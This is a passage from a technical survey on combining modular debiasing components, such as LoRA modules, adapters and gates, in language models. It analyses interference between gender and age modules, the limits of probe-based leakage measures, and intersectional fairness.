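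The combined weight change from two LoRA modules is B₁A₁ + B₂A₂. Adding their factor matrices separately gives (B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂), which also contains B₁A₂ and B₂A₁, terms that neither module learned. If each module has rank r, the correct sum can have rank 2r, so it may not fit into one module of the original size. He, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Compress then Merge*, found that compressing the sum back to the original rank favours modules with large changes and disproportionately harms those with small ones. Their method makes the changes more equal in size, then chooses shared directions before merging.

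Debiasing modules can be very unequal, as ModDiffy's gender and age modules are. An operator who keeps the LoRA modules separate and adds them only when needed avoids the compression, but still can't be sure that they will work when added together.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to train one LoRA debiasing module per protected attribute in a large language model and then merge them. The closest design is from image generation, where *FairGen* (2024) trains one adapter per attribute and penalises each new adapter for using the same directions as earlier ones, since it could otherwise undo their effects. The penalty requires access to the earlier adapters but doesn't retrain them, which would suit an operator who adds attributes one at a time.

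### Evidence from merging ordinary modules

The remaining evidence is about skills and behaviour, not bias. In *Audit Before You Merge*, Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026) merged four public LoRA modules (for mathematics, coding, general language tasks and medicine) into Llama 3.1 8B. They tested the merged model on school mathematics (GSM8K) and programming problems (HumanEval).

| How the four modules were merged | Mathematics | Coding |
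|---|---|---|
| Not merged (original model) | 0.707 | 0.628 |
| Plain sum | 0.603 | 0.445 |
| Task arithmetic, coefficient 0.5 | 0.705 | 0.561 |
| TIES | 0.712 | 0.543 |
| DARE | 0.622 | 0.457 |

Most of the mathematics loss may come from the modules' separate effects rather than from interference between them. On its own, the mathematics module lowered the score by 0.047 and the general language module by 0.053, while the medical module raised it by 0.016 and the coding module was neutral. These effects add up to a loss of 0.084. The actual loss was 0.104, with a standard error of about 0.013 on each score. The same breakdown isn't possible for coding, because the paper reports only one module's separate effect on the coding score.

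Task arithmetic recovered the mathematics score by halving every module's change. None of the modules had clearly improved that score, so weakening them did it no harm. But an operator wants debiasing modules to take effect, and halving their changes might protect accuracy while leaving half the bias.

Aharon and colleagues also found that many public modules are unfit to merge. One of their candidates was listed for Llama 3.1 but had been trained on Llama 3, and including it raised the mathematics loss from 9.2 to 21.7 points. Another had weight changes too small to have any effect. They checked a random sample of 80 public LoRA modules, and only 7.5% had both a matching base model and a weight change of meaningful size. A shared debiasing module would need the same checks. The size check might also have caught the very short gender vector in BERT.

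Merging can change a model's behaviour in ways that a test of skills would miss. Zou (2026), in *Adapter Merging Reactivates Latent Reasoning Traces*, combined a LoRA module trained on medical text with one trained to follow instructions. As the medical module's share grew, the model increasingly wrote out its reasoning even when told not to. Zou traces the conflict between the modules to the last 6 to 10 layers. If debiasing modules also conflict in the last layers, ModDiffy's age module would be at risk, because most of its changes are in the last three layers of BERT.

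The evidence for this mechanism is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The paper's headline figure, a 3- to 15-fold increase in unwanted reasoning, compares the medical module alone with the instruction module alone, so it doesn't measure an effect of merging. The evidence for the mechanism's location comes mainly from comparing models' internal vectors under prompts that allow or forbid reasoning. Suppressing the direction that Zou identified cut failures in one reasoning model from over 80% to under 35%, but the intervention acted on the final word scores, not on the layers themselves.

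### Weighting modules for each input

A fixed merge applies the same mixture to every request. Lee, Das and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA on the Go*, choose the mixture separately for each input, without training a router. They attach all the modules, run the input through the model once, and measure how strongly each module responds in the last transformer block:

sᵢ = ‖ΔWᵢ · h‖

weightᵢ = sᵢ / (sum of s over the selected modules)

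Here h is the block's input vector for the last word piece, and ΔWᵢ is module i's weight change. The method keeps the 20 strongest of 260 modules and blends their outputs, so the model's weights don't change and different requests can use different mixtures. It beat methods that need training by up to 3.6% on some kinds of task. Its two versions averaged 38.3% and 40.0% on a set of hard reasoning tasks with Llama 3.1 8B, while a simpler method that averages modules trained on similar text reached 42.5%.

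For debiasing, this would let a gender module act mainly on texts that activate it. Lan and colleagues switch their single gender module on and off in a similar way. But a module can respond strongly to a text that shouldn't be debiased. For example, a query about pregnancy symptoms might strongly activate a gender module even though the search engine needs the gender information. The weights also add up to 1, so the modules would weaken one another's effects, as in *MAFIA*.

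### Storing and switching vectors

If sums of vectors work, an operator can apply bias vectors and switch them off, as with ModDiffy's post-hoc modules, and give each its own coefficient. Bias vectors carry a risk that the other modules don't, because adding one instead of subtracting it recreates the deliberately biased model almost exactly. Each vector also fits only the model it came from, so when a provider updates the core model, the operator has to remake every vector or at least test whether the old ones still work.

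## Interference when two debiasing modules run together

An operator with separately trained gender and age modules would like to switch on both and get both effects. Only a few experiments have tested anything close to this in language models, mostly on PAN16 because its tweets are labeled for both attributes. In the most direct test, two modules worked well together in BERT-Base but lost much of their effect in the smaller BERT-Mini.

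### How to measure interference

Interference is a change in one module's effect, or in task accuracy, caused by switching on another module. For leakage, a simple measure is the share of a module's reduction that survives. Let L₀ be gender leakage without debiasing, L₁ the leakage with the gender module alone, and L₁₂ the leakage with the gender and age modules together. Then

surviving share = (L₀ − L₁₂) / (L₀ − L₁)

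Suppose the gender module alone lowers gender leakage from 70% to 55%, and leakage is 58% when the age module is added. The reduction falls from 15 points to 12, so 80% of it remains. If 100% remained, adding the age module would have no effect on gender leakage.

Spillover can hide interference. For example, the gender module may remove 15 points of gender leakage when it runs alone, but only 2 points when it is added to an age module that has already brought gender leakage down to 60%. The surviving share of 80% then overstates what the gender module still contributes, though an operator who only wants low leakage may not mind. It helps to check the extra reduction as well, although a small one can also mean that both modules remove the same information.

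Task accuracy should be checked separately. A module can lower accuracy even when it runs alone, so two modules interfere only if together they lower it by more than we would expect from their separate losses.

### Why separately trained modules interfere

Let f(θ) be one of the numbers in z for a particular text, computed with the core weights θ. A module adds a weight change δ₁. If the change is small, a second-order Taylor expansion gives

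f(θ + δ₁) ≈ f(θ) + gᵀδ₁ + ½ δ₁ᵀHδ₁

Here g contains the first derivatives of f, which measure how strongly each weight affects the output. H contains the second derivatives, which measure how much one weight's effect depends on another weight. With a second module, the expansion becomes

f(θ + δ₁ + δ₂) ≈ f(θ) + [gᵀδ₁ + ½ δ₁ᵀHδ₁] + [gᵀδ₂ + ½ δ₂ᵀHδ₂] + δ₁ᵀHδ₂

The brackets contain the modules' separate effects. The last term, the cross term, appears only when both modules are on. When δ₁ is trained alone, δ₂ is zero, which makes the cross term zero, so the training loss does not limit how large that term becomes once both modules are on. Joint training computes the loss with both changes in place, so the loss includes the cross term.

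Giving the modules different weights to change doesn't remove the problem. Written out, the cross term is

δ₁ᵀHδ₂ = Σ Hⱼₖ · δ₁ⱼ · δ₂ₖ, over all pairs of weights j and k

If no weight belongs to both modules, the terms with j = k disappear, but the others remain. In the earlier example of two weights in a row, one module added 0.1 to the first weight and the other subtracted 0.2 from the second. The output is the product of the weights, so H₁₂ = 1 and the cross term is 0.1 × (−0.2) = −0.02, which is exactly the difference between the expected output of 0.90 and the actual 0.88. Similarly, a weight change in layer 3 of a transformer alters the vectors that reach layer 12, where another module's changed weights act on them.

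Multiplied gates have a cross term too. A gate of 0.7 running alone removes 0.3 of a signal, so if the effects of two such gates added, 0.4 of the signal would remain. Multiplying the gates leaves 0.49, and the difference, 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, is the cross term.

One module can undo another's effect because both act inside the network. When an age module changes the weights, the network computes a new vector z from the text, which still contains clues to gender, so gender information that had been removed can return. If the age module only processed the finished z, it couldn't restore gender information that z had already lost, although it could make any remaining information easier for a probe to find.

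### When the attributes are correlated

Two modules can interfere even when the cross term is zero. Suppose one number in z is 0 for younger women, and being a man and being older each add 1 point. If 70% of the men and 30% of the women are older, the average is 1.7 for men and 0.3 for women. Age accounts for 0.4 of that 1.4-point gap.

An age module that removes only the age part narrows the gender gap from 1.4 to 1.0. A gender module trained alone closes the whole gap by subtracting 1.4 from every man's number, because its debiasing loss doesn't depend on where the gap comes from.

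| Modules switched on | Average for men | Average for women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| Age | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Gender | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Both | −0.4 | 0 | −0.4 |

The age module helps when it runs alone but does harm when it runs with the gender module. Together they remove the shared 0.4 twice, which makes gender readable again with the sign reversed. Shirafuji's team warned about this overcorrection when bias vectors overlap.

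Correlation can also have the opposite effect. If two modules each remove only part of a shared signal, running both may remove more of it than either does alone. The outcome depends on how much of the signal each module removes by itself.

In research on other kinds of debiasing, reducing bias on some attributes has worsened it on others in some cases and improved it in others. Paraschou and colleagues cite a study of conventional machine learning by Chen and colleagues, in which improving fairness for one attribute reduced it for others in 57.5% of scenarios on average, and in up to 88.3%. They also cite Dang and colleagues, who found that the harm depends on the debiasing method and, above all, on how strongly the attributes are correlated. *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* debiased BERT and two smaller related models for gender and race only, and scores also improved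 for socioeconomic status, nationality, religion and physical appearance.

### Adding ModDiffy's gender and age modules

In the most direct test, Hauzenberger and colleagues trained gender and age difference subnetworks for the same core model on PAN16, then added both to its weights without further training. The table shows leakage in percent after adversarial training, averaged over five runs, with standard deviations in brackets. "Own module" means the module for the attribute in that row.

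| Model and training | Attribute | No debiasing | Own module | Other module | Both | Surviving share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base, post-hoc | gender | 70.4 (2.2) | 57.0 (1.0) | 63.7 (0.9) | 57.7 (1.2) | 95% |
| BERT-Base, post-hoc | age | 53.6 (3.2) | 31.7 (2.8) | 45.4 (1.3) | 32.0 (2.8) | 99% |
| BERT-Base, parallel | gender | 70.4 (2.2) | 53.0 (1.6) | 53.8 (1.9) | 52.8 (1.7) | 101% |
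| BERT-Base, parallel | age | 53.6 (3.2) | 30.1 (1.0) | 32.2 (1.1) | 30.2 (0.8) | 100% |
| BERT-Mini, post-hoc | gender | 64.8 (0.6) | 55.7 (1.2) | 62.3 (0.5) | 59.3 (0.6) | 60% |
| BERT-Mini, post-hoc | age | 46.8 (0.3) | 34.8 (0.8) | 42.7 (0.6) | 37.3 (1.2) | 79% |
| BERT-Mini, parallel | gender | 64.8 (0.6) | 55.9 (0.8) | 61.3 (0.5) | 60.7 (1.0) | 46% |
| BERT-Mini, parallel | age | 46.8 (0.3) | 37.6 (1.2) | 41.7 (0.7) | 39.6 (1.6) | 78% |

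Almost all of each module's reduction survives in BERT-Base, but between a fifth and over half of it disappears in BERT-Mini. Treating the runs as independent gives each surviving share a standard error of 2 to 9 percentage points. The BERT-Base figures are therefore compatible with no interference, while chance is very unlikely to explain the gender results in BERT-Mini. In that model, the evidence of interference is weakest for age after parallel training, where the surviving share is only a little over two standard errors below 100%.

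The 46% figure understates the worst case, which is BERT-Mini with parallel training. Gender leakage there is 61.3% with the age module alone and 60.7% after adding the gender module. This 0.6-point reduction is within the noise, while the gender module removes 8.9 points when it runs alone.

Hauzenberger's team conclude that the combined modules perform about as well as the single ones under both training schedules, and that merging them is viable. This is a fair reading of the BERT-Base results in their main text, but the BERT-Mini results in their appendix contradict it. They are more cautious when discussing limitations, noting that one dataset with two attributes can't support strong conclusions about other combinations.

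No explanation for the difference between the two models has been tested. BERT-Mini has only four layers and vectors of 256 numbers, so gender and age may share more of the same features. Its modules could also change up to 5% of the weights, compared with 1% in the other model. If two modules each changed a random 5% of the weights, one in twenty of the weights changed by the first would also be changed by the second, compared with one in a hundred at 1%. Larger language models might therefore show less interference, but two small models with different module size limits are weak evidence for this.

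In BERT-Base after post-hoc training, combining the two modules kept almost all of the leakage reductions but lowered task accuracy. Accuracy was 93.5% without debiasing, 93.7% with either module alone and 92.3% with both. Since neither module lowers accuracy by itself, the 1.4-point loss is interference. Parallel training showed no such loss.

### High survival without separate control

The parallel results in BERT-Base are weak evidence about combining modules, even though they look perfect, because each module alone also hides the other's attribute. The gender module alone reduces age leakage to 32.2%, close to the 30.1% that the age module achieves. The age module hides gender almost as well as the gender module does. An operator therefore can't use these modules to hide gender but keep age information.

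Part of this effect may come from the core model, because it trains alongside the modules and its own leakage is unknown. The gender module changes only 0.01% of the weights, yet age leakage with this module alone is 21 points lower than in the ordinary fine-tuned model. If the core already leaks less, the surviving share partly measures the core. Post-hoc training avoids this problem because the core is the fine-tuned model itself.

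Maximum mean discrepancy gives an even clearer example of high survival without selective control. With post-hoc modules in BERT-Base:

| Modules switched on | Gender leakage | Age leakage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.4% | 53.6% |
| Gender | 66.2% | 46.2% |
| Age | 66.6% | 46.5% |
| Both | 66.4% | 46.6% |

The surviving shares are 95% for gender and 99% for age, but switching on either module has almost the same effect. The modules may have learned the same general change, perhaps as a side effect of further training on the task.

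Hauzenberger's team attribute the spillover on PAN16 to a correlation between gender and age in the data. That is plausible, but they infer the correlation from the leakage results and don't report how the gender and age labels are related. A general change in the representation, such as one that makes all author information harder to extract, would produce the same pattern.

### Fused adapters and multiplied gates

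Kumar and colleagues report that when DAM was used for both attributes in BERT-Base, leakage was 51.6% for gender and 22.0% for age, close to the chance levels of 50% and 20%. The single-attribute versions gave similar results, with 52.8% for gender and 21.2% for age. Leakage was also similar in BERT-Mini with both attributes, at 53.3% for gender and 21.9% for age. Task accuracy in BERT-Base did not fall, at 92.4% compared with 92.3% for the task adapter alone.

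These figures show no sign of interference, but they don't measure the effect of an operator switching on a second module. The fusion layer for both attributes was trained on both debiasing losses, so it could learn to correct any conflict between the adapters. The surviving share can't be interpreted the same way here, because switching versions also replaces the fusion layer.

Spillover was also large in DAM, although Kumar's team describe it as "slight". The gender-only version lowered age leakage in BERT-Base from 42.9% to 28.1%, about two thirds of the reduction the age-only version achieved. The age-only version lowered gender leakage from 70.0% to 59.2%.

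Masoudian and colleagues tested two multiplied gates in BERT-Mini, one for age and one for gender, each with an adjustable strength ω. As they increased ω, accuracy stayed stable and leakage gradually fell, but changing ω for one attribute also changed the leakage of the other. One of the settings they list as having the lowest leakage for both attributes is ω = 1 for age and only 0.1 for gender.

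At ω = 0.1, the gender gate works at log₂(1.1) ≈ 14% of its full strength, so the age gate must have accounted for much of the gender debiasing. Raising the gender gate to full strength brought no further benefit for the two attributes together. The paper says the training procedure was the same as for one attribute, but doesn't specify whether each gate was trained with the other active, so it can't show whether gates trained in isolation can simply be multiplied.

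The three sets of PAN16 results are not directly comparable. Age leakage for the ordinary fine-tuned BERT-Mini was 46.8% in the ModDiffy experiments, 30.8% in the DAM experiments and 40.9% in the ConGater experiments. These gaps are larger than most of the effects under discussion. The papers also differ in how many runs they average and how they score the probes. DAM's combined age leakage in BERT-Base was 22.0%, compared with 32.0% for ModDiffy's added post-hoc modules, but because of these differences the lower figure is not good evidence that DAM removes age information better.

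### Separate or joint training?

DAM, which trains a separate adapter for each attribute, mostly leaks less than a model fine-tuned against both attributes at once. This appears to conflict with the ModDiffy experiments, where one module trained on both attributes usually leaks less than two separately trained modules added together. The table shows leakage in percent after adversarial training for both attributes.

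| Experiment | Set-up | BERT-Base, gender | BERT-Base, age | BERT-Mini, gender | BERT-Mini, age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModDiffy | Joint fine-tuning | 51.7 | 33.9 | 57.0 | 38.5 |
| ModDiffy | Two post-hoc modules, added | 57.7 | 32.0 | 59.3 | 37.3 |
| ModDiffy | One post-hoc module for both | 52.6 | 30.9 | 56.7 | 35.1 |
| ModDiffy | Two parallel modules, added | 52.8 | 30.2 | 60.7 | 39.6 |
| ModDiffy | One parallel module for both | 52.3 | 28.3 | 55.5 | 33.7 |
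| DAM | Joint fine-tuning | 52.0 | 27.4 | 59.1 | 24.9 |
| DAM | One adapter for the task and both attributes | 52.9 | 21.8 | 57.0 | 26.7 |
| DAM | Separate adapters with a fusion layer | 51.6 | 22.0 | 53.3 | 21.9 |

ModDiffy's joint module has lower leakage than the added modules in all eight comparisons. Some differences are within the noise, but three exceed 5 points. The joint module has the same size limit as each separate one, so its advantage doesn't come from being allowed to change more weights. It also avoids the loss of accuracy in BERT-Base, scoring 93.6% after post-hoc training, compared with 92.3% for the added modules.

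The joint module's advantage depends on the training signal. With maximum mean discrepancy, the joint module leaked less in only two of eight comparisons, and the added modules leaked less in five. Most of those modules were already weak on their own, so interference had less of an effect to reduce.

The results don't conflict, because the experiments compare different things. ModDiffy's comparison keeps the kind of module the same and varies whether the attributes are trained together. DAM and joint fine-tuning differ in many ways, including which weights can change and how many training stages there are. Both also train on the two debiasing losses together, DAM in its fusion layer and joint fine-tuning in the whole model. DAM's success therefore shows that separately trained modules can work well together after a joint training stage, but not that they can do so without one.

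Joint fine-tuning may also be an unusually weak baseline for age. In BERT-Base, the single adapter trained on both attributes had about the same leakage as DAM, although its accuracy was lower (89.9% compared with 92.4%). In the ModDiffy experiments, the joint modules also leaked 3 to 6 points less age information than joint fine-tuning. These results suggest that confining debiasing to a limited set of new parameters helps, but not that each attribute needs its own set.

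Kumar's team attribute DAM's advantage to preventing "catastrophic forgetting", which usually means losing an earlier skill while learning a later one. But joint fine-tuning trains on both attributes throughout, so a conflict between simultaneous goals seems a better description. In BERT-Mini, adding the age loss raised gender leakage from 54.6% to 59.1%. Kumar's team also write that joint fine-tuning fails to debias age, although in BERT-Base it lowered age leakage from 42.3% to 27.4%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points over three runs. The method therefore looks more unreliable than ineffective.

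With only a few attributes, an operator could avoid interference between modules by training a joint module for every combination. Three attributes need seven modules, which would take up about 62 megabytes at ModDiffy's 1% limit. Ten attributes need 1,023 modules, or about 9 gigabytes. The storage might be acceptable, but few operators would want to train and test that many modules.

### Three or more attributes

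No published experiment appears to add three or more separately trained debiasing modules to a language model without further training. *MAFIA* and the recommender system of Cui and colleagues both handle more than two attributes, but both use further training for the combination.

In principle, projections are a simpler way to combine attributes, because an operator can remove the directions that reveal any of them in one step, without choosing an order. Kumar's team wrote that they knew of no principled way to apply iterative null-space projection to several attributes, but *Evaluating Debiasing Techniques for Intersectional Biases* (Subramanian, Han and colleagues, 2021) had already proposed an extension of the method that does so. The greater obstacle is the loss of accuracy. On PAN16 in BERT-Base, projecting out age alone reduced task accuracy to 49.8%, about chance for two equally common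 classes, so removing gender as well would be unlikely to help.

The closest evidence for four attributes comes from image generation. *FairGen* trains a small adapter for each category of an attribute, such as "female", and picks one category at random for each image so that the images match a target mix. Its adapters push images towards a category, whereas debiasing modules like ModDiffy's remove information. The main measure is the distance between the actual and intended mix of groups, where 0 is a perfect match.

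The distance was 0.214 for the original image generator. Controlling both gender and race reduced it to 0.143 without any protection against interference, and to 0.047 with a penalty on overlap between the adapters' directions. Images also matched their text prompts better with the penalty. These results are the strongest evidence that a remedy for interference can work, although the paper also states that strict orthogonality is "not essential" for strong debiasing.

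A further test extended the method from gender to race, age and body type:

| Attributes controlled | Distance from the intended mix |
|---|---|
| Gender | 0.041 |
| Gender and race | 0.042 |
| Gender, race and age | 0.044 |
| Gender, race, age and body type | 0.045 |

*FairGen* reports an almost constant distance as attributes are added, but this could hide growing interference because the scale also seems to change with the number of groups. The original generator scores 0.424 on gender alone but 0.214 on gender and race together, even though adding race to the test can't have made its images fairer. The paper's main results also give a distance of only 0.003 for gender alone, and the paper doesn't explain why this differs from the gender-only figure in this comparison.

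Adding modules also adds cross terms. Three modules form three pairs, and ten form 45. Third-order terms, which involve three modules at once, can also matter, so a larger combination may fail even if every pair works.

### Possible remedies

The simplest remedy is to weaken the modules. Halving two weight changes roughly halves their direct effects but reduces their cross term to a quarter. This also weakens the debiasing, so it makes sense only if the modules overshoot when they run together.

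An orthogonality penalty preserves more of each module's strength. *Fairness-Aware Low-Rank Adaptation Under Demographic Privacy Constraints* applies one between a LoRA module that has learned a sensitive attribute and the module for the main task. The same penalty could separate a gender module from an age module, and it would need access only to the older module's weights. But it doesn't directly control the cross term. In the example of two weights applied one after the other, the changes (0.1, 0) and (0, −0.2) are orthogonal, yet their cross term is −0.02. A penalty on the modules' combined effect on z would address the problem more directly, but it would require running the model with both modules during training.

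Another option is to train each new module with the existing ones switched on and frozen. The loss for an age module would then be computed at θ + δ_gender + δ_age, so it would include the cross term. This is promising because training only the second gate recovered most of the lost performance in Gurgurov's steering experiments. However, an age module trained this way may depend on the gender module and work worse alone. Switching the gender module on and off at random during training would expose the age module to both conditions.

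The order of training could matter too. Chand and colleagues suggest debiasing one attribute after another, ordered by how independent each is of the rest, but they leave testing this to future work. It would require estimating that independence before training starts, which could be done using spillover measurements from existing modules.

An operator who already has two finished modules could add them and retrain briefly on the task loss and both debiasing losses. To keep the original modules usable alone, the operator would store the correction as a third, small weight change that runs only when both are on. Ten attributes would require at most 45 pair corrections, far fewer than the 1,023 joint modules needed to have one for each combination. However, pair corrections would work for larger combinations only if they didn't interfere with one another. DAM's fusion layer gives some reason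 to expect that a joint training stage can repair conflicts, but no one appears to have tested such a correction on separately trained debiasing modules.

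## What low leakage does and does not show

Most of the leakage experiments rest on an argument with four claims, given here for gender:

1. Newly trained probes can't predict gender from the vector z.
2. So z contains no information about gender.
3. So predictions made from z don't depend on gender.
4. So the model treats women and men fairly.

Claim 3 does follow from claim 2, at least for the population tested. The rest of the argument is much weaker.

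### When a new probe succeeds

Elazar and Goldberg, in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained a small network to judge the sentiment of tweets while an adversary tried to predict race from the network's vector for each tweet. After 50 rounds of training, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0%, so race seemed to have been removed from the vectors. A new classifier with the same architecture, trained and tested on the same data, reached 56.0%. On tweets not used in the adversarial training, it reached 59.7%.

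The same thing happened with other attributes and with a second task, predicting whether a tweet mentions another user. The table shows the new classifier's accuracy, where chance is 50%.

| Task and attribute | No adversary | One adversary | Five adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 54.8% |
| Mentions, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | – |
| Mentions, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 54.1% |
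| Mentions, age (two groups) | 59.4% | 57.3% | 55.7% |

Using five adversaries helped but did not remove everything, and with ten the network could not learn its main task.

The DAM and ModDiffy teams avoid the basic mistake by training new probes after debiasing, but all five of their probes have the same two-layer design. *Provably Fair Representations* (2017) objects that such tests show only that "some particular learner" failed.

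Later work suggests that the objection matters in practice. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, tried several kinds of non-linear probe on fine-tuned BERT and reported the most accurate. On three datasets, the best earlier removal method still left that probe 12 to 14 points above chance. Their own method, Obliviator, came close to chance. It transforms z in many small steps, each of which reduces a measure of statistical dependence:

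HSIC = (1/n²) · trace(K H L H)

For n texts, the matrix K contains the similarity between each pair of vectors, L contains the similarity between each pair of attribute labels, and H subtracts averages. The result is large when texts with similar vectors tend to come from the same group. With suitable kernels, its true value is 0 only if z and the attribute are independent. For two groups, this is much the same as maximum mean discrepancy, which gave weak results in ModDiffy. Obliviator's success may therefore come more from its gradual training than from the measure.

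DAM's 51.6% gender leakage on PAN16 is encouraging, but a different kind of probe might recover more gender information. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) calls non-linear erasure "largely an open problem", and *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) finds that earlier non-linear methods give only limited guarantees. But Akbari's team did not test debiasing modules.

### What a probe learns

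A probe can also predict gender from z when z contains no separate record of it. Subramanian and colleagues used a subset of BIOS with only surgeons and nurses, in which 90% of the surgeons are men and 87% of the nurses are women. If the two jobs are equally common and z stores only the job, a probe that predicts "man" for every surgeon and "woman" for every nurse has a balanced accuracy of about 89%. Reducing leakage to 50% would mean making z much worse at distinguishing the jobs.

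Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that even if some features reveal the attribute perfectly, a probe may also rely on task features that correlate with the attribute. A removal method guided by that probe can then erase useful task information, leave the attribute in place, or do both. They also prove that a clean representation and one that still contains the attribute can give an adversary the same accuracy. The one that still contains the attribute may be better for the task, so training can favour it. The proofs assume fixed features and linear classifiers.

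They tested RoBERTa without these assumptions, starting with classifiers that did not use the attribute at all. A removal method should leave such classifiers unchanged. Whenever the task label and the attribute were correlated, repeated null-space projection reduced task accuracy to chance on MNLI and to below 60% on PAN16. Adversarial training made an MNLI classifier that had not used negation words start relying on them.

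To detect such reliance without a probe, Kumar, Tan and Sharma look at examples that go against the usual correlation, such as male nurses:

spuriousness = | 1 − (accuracy of the tested model) / (accuracy of a clean model) |

If the tested model gets 60% of these examples right and a clean model gets 80%, the score is 0.25. On PAN16, adversarial removal of gender did not significantly lower this score compared with ordinary training. This is a reason for caution about combined modules, which are tested mainly on PAN16. However, the experiment artificially varied the correlation between task and gender and did not use modules.

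Balancing the groups within each task class reduces this risk on BIOS and FDCL18, but for PAN16 the DAM and ModDiffy papers describe balancing only the task labels.

### From the vector to the decision

If z is independent of gender, every prediction computed from z alone is independent of it too. When some leakage remains, there is still a limit on how much the predictions can differ, because any decision can serve as a probe. Suppose a model accepts 59% of men and 41% of women. Guessing "man" for everyone accepted and "woman" for everyone rejected is right for 59% of each group, so leakage must be at least 59%. In general,

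difference in acceptance rates ≤ 2 × leakage − 1

With leakage of 58.9% on BIOS, DAM could still have a difference of up to 18 points for any one occupation. ModDiffy's parallel version, with leakage of 53.7%, could have a difference of up to 7 points. These limits assume that no better probe exists, and the differences could be larger if one does.

The limit also applies only to the population tested. Suppose z records only whether a biography mentions a research paper. If half of the women and half of the men in the test set mention one, leakage is 50%. If 70% of the men and 40% of the women among next year's applicants mention one, leakage rises to 65% even though the model is the same. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (2021) proves that no fixed representation can guarantee equal decision rates for every classifier and every population.

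A model with high leakage may encode gender without using it in its predictions. On PAN16, ModDiffy's task head uses only one direction of a 768-dimensional vector, so a probe might find gender in a direction that has no effect on the prediction.

### Equal decisions, unequal errors

A representation with no gender information can still serve one group much worse than another. Suppose 200 women and 200 men apply for a job, half of each group are qualified, and the representation z stores only the model's decision.

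| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants accepted | 60 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Unqualified applicants accepted | 40 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| All applicants accepted | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 |
| Wrong decisions | 80 of 200 | 20 of 200 |

The model accepts half of each group, so a probe that predicts gender from the verdict scores 50%. But the model makes four times as many mistakes about women as about men. This could happen if its training data came mostly from men and it never learned how qualified women describe their work.

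Demographic parity means equal acceptance rates across groups. Equality of odds is stricter and requires equal rates across groups among the qualified and also among the unqualified. In an appendix, Elazar and Goldberg claim to prove that on balanced data a representation without the attribute guarantees both. Their proof works for demographic parity. For equality of odds, they show only that the two acceptance rates have the same sum in each group, then assume that each rate is equal across groups. In the table, the rates sum to 100 in both groups (60 + 40 and 90 + 10) but differ between them.

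*Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?* (Shen, Han and colleagues, 2022) tests the link between leakage and errors, using classifiers trained on BIOS and on a set of tweets labeled for sentiment and dialect. Its fairness score is 100 minus the typical gap, in percentage points, between the two groups' true positive rates.

| Method | Tweets: fairness | Tweets: leakage | BIOS: fairness | BIOS: leakage |
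|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 61.2 | 87.9% | 85.1 | 98.0% |
| Null-space projection | 85.6 | 86.7% | 88.6 | 97.6% |
| Adversarial training | 90.4 | 78.8% | 90.6 | 88.6% |
| Model uses the attribute directly | 90.1 | 100.0% | 90.4 | 100.0% |
| Training that mixes the groups' vectors | 88.1 | 54.2% | 84.3 | 76.3% |

The model that uses the attribute directly has complete leakage and is among the fairest. On BIOS, the method with the lowest leakage is slightly less fair than ordinary training. Across methods, the correlation between low leakage and fairness was 0.072 on the tweets and −0.222 on BIOS.

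These correlations come from only five groups of methods, and no BIOS model's leakage came close to chance. They also don't rule out a benefit from lowering leakage within a single method. When Akbari and colleagues removed race from tweet representations, the groups' decision rates and true positive rates moved closer together.

Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that DAM does not directly ensure that groups receive a balanced quality of service. Hauzenberger and colleagues say they test only fairness through blindness and leave other definitions to future work. Both papers report task accuracy for all people combined, although BIOS is well suited to comparing true positive rates by gender.

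### When two clean probes miss a combination

Combined modules raise a problem that a single module doesn't have. For example, suppose there are four equally common groups and a vector of three numbers, which record gender, age and the product of the two.

| Group | Gender | Age | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young women | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Older women | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Young men | −1 | +1 | −1 |
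| Older men | −1 | −1 | +1 |

Suppose a representation of four equally sized groups consists of three numbers, which encode gender as 1 or −1, age as 1 or −1, and the product of the two. A gender module sets the first number to 0 and an age module sets the second to 0. The product remains, and it separates young women and older men from older women and young men. Within each of these pairs, half the people are women and half are young, so a gender probe and an age probe both score 50%, which is chance. A probe that predicts which of the four groups someone belongs to also scores 50%, but chance for four groups is 25%. The modules have removed the information about each attribute alone but left half of the information about their combination.

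A classifier could use the product to reject every older woman and every young man while still accepting half of each sex and half of each age group.

Joint training doesn't solve this if it uses one adversary for gender and another for age, because neither can detect the product of the two attributes. Joint training would need an adversary that predicts the combined groups. On PAN16, two genders and five age groups make ten combinations, with chance accuracy at 10%. The DAM and ModDiffy papers report separate gender and age probes but no probe for the ten groups, so the low leakage they report doesn't show that information about the combined groups is gone.

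A real model is unlikely to store only the product, so the practical question is how much separate debiasing misses. Subramanian and colleagues tested this on hate-speech detection with four two-valued attributes (gender, age, location and race). Each attribute can take either value or be ignored, which gives 3⁴ − 1 = 80 overlapping groups. They trained models with limits on how far each group's true positive rate could differ from the overall rate, and allowed up to a 10% loss in performance.

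The worst-affected of the 80 groups differed from the overall rate by 27.4 points with limits only on the separate attributes, and by 15.0 points with limits on all 80 groups. But the average difference was lower with separate limits (3.1 points compared with 4.7). On surgeons and nurses, with gender and economic status as the attributes, the worst difference was also lower with separate limits (10.2 points compared with 13.7). Separate debiasing can therefore miss badly affected combinations, but it doesn't always.

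*A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning* (2023) found relatively little work on debiasing combined groups. Modular debiasing is hard to extend to these groups, since training a separate module for each of the 80 would defeat the purpose of having only four.

### Do stereotype scores predict unfair behaviour?

For modules trained on swapped identity words, papers usually report a CrowS-Pairs or StereoSet score instead of leakage. These scores also have problems.

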